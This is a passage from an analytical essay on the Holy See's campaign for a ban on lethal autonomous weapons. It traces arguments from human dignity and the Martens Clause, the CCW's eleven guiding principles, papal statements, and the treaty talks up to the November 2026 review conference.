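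Lambert's deeper reply is that even an innovative machine follows prescribed rules, while a human being can step back and change the whole framework. He adds that a perfect imitation of a person would still be an imitation. Engineers do choose the procedure by which a model learns, but brain cells also follow the laws of physics, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot make judgements. To answer that comparison, Lambert has to hold that human thought is more than a physical process.

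The Church has such a view and relies on it more openly in its recent texts. In a June 2024 address published by the Vatican (2024), Pope Francis said that a machine makes a technical choice using either "well-defined criteria" or "statistical inferences", and contrasted this with human choice. His description covers learning systems, so his argument no longer depends on machines only following rules. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a document on artificial intelligence, also begins by distinguishing machine intelligence from human intelligence, then sets out a Christian understanding of human intelligence. Governments that do not share this understanding will probably want to know how well the machine performs.

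The Holy See has a more practical argument about performance. In August 2021, two months after the pope had appointed Jurkovič to Canada, the mission warned the GGE about swarms of unsupervised weapons in cities. It was concerned that the weapons could mistake their targets because of a hidden bias learned from "a limited set of data samples" (Catholic Review, 2021). Engineers can at least partly test for such bias, and a treaty could require them to.

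### Can a lawful killing wrong its victim?

Tomasi had said in 2014 that making an autonomous weapon comply with the law would not fix its basic flaw. Mauri argues that the Holy See would object even if such a weapon lawfully attacked an enemy combatant and raised no problem of accountability. On this argument, killing a person is compatible with human dignity only if someone who understands what killing means decides to do it. A machine has no such understanding and registers the person as data, so its attack wrongs the victim even when it is accurate and lawful.

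For the Church, the enemy remains another self, made in God's image. Others reach a similar conclusion without relying on this belief. Mauri cites Peter Asaro, who argues that a killing has meaning only if someone does it intentionally and for a reason. Christof Heyns, who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings, compared the weapons to a "mechanized pesticide". Thompson Chengeta drew on the African idea of *Ubuntu*, that nobody can exist as a human being in isolation, to argue that the weapons disrespect the people they target.

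War was often impersonal long before autonomous weapons. Lambert reports the objection that high-altitude bombing is just as unworthy of human beings as using these weapons. He replies that distance only separates the attacker from the victim, whereas autonomy deliberately cuts the link between the attacker and the weapon. He admits that anti-personnel mines already cut that link to some extent.

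Artillery is a difficult case for the argument. A gunner who shells a trench understands what killing means, but does not know who is in it or choose among them. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon against the same trench may understand just as much. If the first killing respects the enemy's dignity, it is hard to see why the second does not. The best reply is probably that the gunner chooses where the shell will land, while the autonomous weapon selects which person to attack. Whether that difference matters morally is the point in dispute. A civilian near the trench might care more about which weapon was less likely to kill her.

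Mauri limits his argument to human targets because he thinks it depends too closely on the victim's humanity to extend, as it stands, to attacks on objects. This would allow a system that shoots down rockets, which the strict 2016 test for human control did not clearly allow. The boundary is less clear when people are inside the object, as with the heat-seeking munition, which targets a vehicle but kills its crew.

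### The dispute over the Martens Clause

The Martens Clause offers a way to turn this moral objection into a legal one. It is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where delegates disagreed about how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Some states, especially the military powers, wanted to treat them as irregular fighters, who could be executed, while smaller states wanted to give them combatant status. The clause was a deliberately vague compromise. It states that where no treaty rule applies, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

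Lawyers disagree about how much this adds to the law. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, whom Mauri cites, argue that the clause can at most fill gaps in the law, and that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Tyler Evans goes further and calls the appeal to the clause an incentive for "sensationalist, fear-mongering rhetoric". No weapon has ever been banned on the basis of the clause alone, which supports their side. Courts have mostly used it to support conclusions they could reach from other rules, or to reject the argument that anything not forbidden must be allowed. When the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in the 1990s, many governments denied that the clause was binding.

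Mauri replies that the clause lists humanity and conscience separately from custom, so they would be redundant if they added nothing. He finds some support in Antonio Cassese, who thought the clause lets a customary rule form with less state practice than usual, provided the belief in a legal duty is strong. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view in 2000. Mauri then argues that human control over killing is an old requirement that nobody wrote down, because until recently there was no alternative. Now that machines could remove that control, states can recognize it as part of what the principle of humanity requires. He concludes that the clause can provide a legal basis for prohibiting autonomous killing even before there is a treaty.

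This is an ingenious explanation of why the law has not addressed the matter, but lawyers could use it to find an unwritten ban on almost any new weapon. Mauri acknowledges that the argument risks being arbitrary, and that most of those who invoke the clause use it only to argue for new law. Human Rights Watch wanted the clause to be central to the talks in August 2018. Two months later its researcher Bonnie Docherty supported a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2019, as she explained in *Banning 'Killer Robots'* (2018).

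It is also unclear how to establish what the public conscience demands. The ICRC noted in its 2018 report on ethics that opinion polls suggested general opposition to autonomous weapons, and it treated such polls as a potential marker of the public conscience. But people may answer differently once their own country is at war and the machines seem likely to save its soldiers. Mauri quotes Human Rights Watch's admission that there was no consensus on the question, even though many people found the idea shocking.

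Jurkovič used the Martens Clause more modestly than Mauri did. In March 2019 he asked how autonomous weapons could respond to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. A government could accept that challenge without agreeing that the weapons were already illegal. Mauri sees no conflict between an unwritten prohibition and the Holy See's request for a treaty, because a written rule is clearer and more likely to change what states do.

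## From the 2019 guiding principles to the treaty talks of 2026

While Jurkovič was asking for a ban, the GGE was drafting a much milder set of principles for autonomous weapons. It agreed on ten "possible guiding principles" in August 2018, under Amandeep Singh Gill, and added an eleventh a year later, under Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia. The CCW parties endorsed the list in November 2019 and gave the group two more years to work on a "normative and operational framework", which could mean either a treaty or non-binding guidance.

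### What the eleven principles require

The first principle on the list is that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. People must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Autonomous weapons must also operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. Before adopting a new weapon, a state must determine whether using it would break international law, a duty that parties to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already had.

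The principle added in 2019 says that "human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use of the weapons is lawful. The interaction may take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life, and its extent should depend on the setting and on what the weapon can do. If a government sent the heat-seeking munition to search a province for a week, it could cite this principle and argue that people had been involved throughout, because engineers tested the munition, lawyers reviewed it and a commander chose the province. A critic could cite the same principle and answer that nobody knew who would be driving through the province on the fifth day.

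Several of the mission's worries from 2016 appear in the list in a weak form. States should consider the risks of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists when they develop the weapons, but they do not have to stop if the risks are high. Under another principle, states should not anthropomorphize the technology. This is close to Jurkovič's objection in 2017 to giving robots an "electronic personality", though the resemblance does not show that he influenced the principle. For governments that expect machines to be more precise than soldiers, the list also includes a principle on using the technology to uphold the law.

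The principles prohibit nothing, do not define an autonomous weapon or say how much control a person must have over one, and do not mention the dignity of the person under attack. A week before the August 2019 session, the campaigner Wareham (2019), in *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, thanked the chair for a draft that catered to many different views but called its measures inadequate. The European Union's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019) was more favourable and praised the chair's "innovative approach".

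### Jurkovič's last two years in Geneva

Jurkovič's view of the principles is much less clear. His speech of 26 March 2019 came five months before the group completed them. According to an undated report on the news site Catholic Focus, he told a meeting of the CCW parties that he was pleased they were talking and agreeing more, especially about the ethics and law of autonomous weapons. He still had serious concerns about those weapons, as well as about explosive and incendiary ones.

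That would fit November 2019, when the parties endorsed the principles. It would fit equally well with November 2018, three months after the first ten appeared. The report mentions neither the principles nor a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it is a short news summary and may have left them out.

He also had fewer occasions to speak, because the pandemic limited the GGE to one formal session, in September 2020, between November 2019 and his departure in June 2021. Anything he or his staff contributed in those months may be in the mission's files or the UN's meeting records. Neither his earlier support for a ban nor the mission's statements after he left show whether he thought the principles were a useful step or a distraction.

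### Why some states preferred principles to a treaty

The dispute over a legally binding instrument is about whether the rules should have legal force and whether they should prohibit any weapons. A treaty that only repeated the eleven principles would bind its parties without forbidding any weapon, while a political declaration could contain a strict ban that no state was legally required to obey. The Holy See wanted both legal force and a prohibition, while the United States, Russia and others wanted neither.

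Their case starts from existing law, which forbids an army to use any weapon, autonomous or not, that it cannot direct at military targets. On this view, armies need good practice in testing, training and legal review, which they can develop without a treaty. The United States accordingly proposed a non-binding code of conduct in December 2021.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that existing law requires a lawful result but does not specify what a person must do to secure it. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret. Two careful armies could reach opposite conclusions about the munition over the province, and neither would have to explain its reasoning to the other. This seems to me the main gap that a treaty could fill, and better testing alone would not close it.

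A treaty is also slow to amend, particularly where one objection can block a change, and engineers may build weapons that its negotiators did not imagine. Principles should be easier to update, though the CCW parties have not changed these eleven.

The most serious objection to the Holy See's case is that the big military powers might not join a treaty. If they stayed out, it would mainly bind states that were not building the weapons, and a modest text that the United States and Russia actually followed might protect more people. A treaty can influence states outside it, because arms makers and allies may avoid a weapon that many governments have banned. But members can also leave, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to do with the landmine treaty in 2025 because they feared Russia. Bans probably last longest on weapons that armies think they can do without, and fewer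 armies now think that about autonomous weapons.

### The Holy See after June 2021

The pope moved Jurkovič to Canada on 5 June 2021, and other people made the Holy See's later statements. The warning about drone swarms, which Catholic Review attributes to the mission, dates from 3 August. In December the Holy See said it was disappointed by the GGE's minimal progress and urged states to work harder for a binding instrument (Zengarini, 2021, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*). It also submitted a working paper, CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3, to that month's Sixth Review Conference. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any advance there towards binding rules.

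Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu then held the Geneva post until 2023, when Archbishop Ettore Balestrero took over. In March 2024 Balestrero stressed the familiar theme that people must stay in control of decisions (Merlo, 2024, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*). By then the GGE was working on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised as governments commented. On 26 August Balestrero called this draft "a valuable foundation" for a shared understanding (Balestrero, 2024, *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*).

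In the same speech, he asked for a binding instrument and, until one exists, an immediate moratorium on developing and using the weapons. Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024) reproduces the passage, in which he also deplored the use of battlefields as "testing grounds" for ever more sophisticated weapons. The moratorium is the clearest addition to what Jurkovič had asked for in 2016, though the headline of the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* (2024) indicates that the Holy See had called for one before that August.

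A moratorium responds to the worry that armies will deploy the weapons while diplomats argue. It also clearly covers development, on which Jurkovič's April 2016 speech had been ambiguous. But governments would have to stop before agreeing what to stop or how to check on each other, and the states furthest ahead would give up the most. A pause is normally easier to accept than a ban because it ends. This one would end only when a treaty replaced it, so a government that opposes the treaty has little reason to agree to the pause.

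Monsignor Daniel Pacho repeated the call in February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body that has been deadlocked for years. He argued that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, moral judgement and "the burden of responsibility" disappear, and war becomes easier to start (Crux, 2026). Jurkovič had made each of these points between 2016 and 2019.

In November 2026 the Holy See submitted a position paper to the Seventh Review Conference, as Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* notes. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the Holy See demanded a moratorium, a binding treaty and a ban on autonomous weapons that choose people as targets.

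That last demand is more precise than anything in the April 2016 speech. Like Mauri's version of the argument from dignity, it covers only human targets, so it would still allow rocket defences and is similarly unclear about crewed vehicles. The ICRC has recommended a similar prohibition since May 2021, which makes the Holy See's position easier for other governments to support than it was in 2016.

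### What the popes added

In June 2024, Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". He asked them to reconsider the development of autonomous weapons and ultimately to ban their use.

His successor, Leo XIV, put the demand for human control into an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, released on 25 May 2026. Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) describes an encyclical as one of the highest forms of Catholic teaching. Leo ruled out leaving the choice to kill to "opaque or automated processes". Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes the passage, along with his request that responsibility be clearly defined at every stage, from the designers to those who rely on the systems for decisions. That request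 partly answers the fear that everyone involved can blame someone else.

Leo also connected the weapons with the decision to go to war, as the mission had in 2016. *'AI needs to be disarmed'* quotes him as writing that the growing ease of deploying them makes war more "feasible". Later, in his message for the World Day of Peace, published in August, he warned against handing military decisions to AI, according to Kathpress' *Leo XIV. mahnt politische Verantwortung im KI-Zeitalter an*.

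On 30 October, two weeks before the review conference, Leo encouraged the states meeting in Geneva to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that he also rejected legal personhood for machines, because it could obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity". Jurkovič had opposed the same proposal at the GGE's first meeting nine years earlier.

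### Autonomous weapons in recent wars

In 2016 the mission predicted an arms race and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. An early sign came in March 2021, while Jurkovič was still in Geneva. A UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made drone that carries explosives, against retreating troops in 2020. The panel described weapons programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that a machine had selected and killed a particular person.

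Accounts from 2026 suggest much wider use. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) mentions Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) adds civil wars elsewhere in Africa. In August the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned in a joint statement that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously. Their wording implies that machines were not yet clearly doing so, at least as they defined it.

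News reports are a poor basis for counting autonomous weapons because they often don't distinguish them from drones steered by a pilot. Many drones in Ukraine fall between the two. An operator finds and marks a vehicle, and software guides the drone over the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. Such a drone is not autonomous under the American definition, because a person picked the target. A software update that let it search for the next vehicle by itself might make it autonomous without changing how it looks.

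The forecast that these weapons would spread widely has held up fairly well, even allowing for loose reporting. There are also signs of an arms race. Crux reports that in January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed the armed forces to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy" into planning and experiments. It is harder to tell whether the weapons make governments more willing to fight. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 mainly with tanks, missiles and infantry, so autonomy can hardly explain that war.

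This history weakens one of Jurkovič's arguments while making his concern look more reasonable. He had asked states to act before a tragedy occurred, but negotiators in 2026 must persuade armies to give up or restrict systems that some of them already use in combat.

### The talks from 2023 to November 2026

In 2023 the CCW parties made the GGE's mandate more concrete by asking it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group could then draft what a treaty might contain even though its members still disagreed about whether to have one. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the work from 2024. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered his rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than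 seventy states held that view.

According to a United Nations transcript (2026), in den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed. The text was not yet public when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement, but campaign groups were already accusing leading countries of stalling.

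Supporters of a treaty were meanwhile building majorities in the UN General Assembly, where one state cannot block a resolution. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. Another, in 2025, won 156 votes and urged the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The 2026 resolution was backed by 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These votes put pressure on the treaty's opponents but do not bind them, and a government can vote for such a resolution without wanting a strict treaty.

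The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Human Rights Watch had put the figure at 130 in May, but the CCW has only 128 parties and some of them are opposed, so the larger number must include states outside the convention. In December 2016, nineteen states had called for a ban. Supporting a binding instrument is not the same as calling for a ban, since an instrument might regulate most autonomous weapons and ban only a few, but the demand for new law has clearly grown.

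The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, Farge reports, and negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words, finishing after four in the morning on 21 November. The parties agreed to spend up to two years developing new rules, but left open whether the result would be legally binding.

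The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement. According to the Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), he told reporters that the parties would start drafting an international instrument. The ICRC (2026) regretted that they had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument, and Deen's headline calls the outcome a dead end. That is too harsh, because the GGE of 2016 could only explore options and this mandate at least aims at new rules. But the parties have moved very little on legal force since 2023, and any one of them can still prevent a treaty in 2028.

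Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW. The General Assembly set up similar talks on nuclear weapons, which led to a 2017 treaty banning the weapons. The Holy See was among the first to ratify it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.
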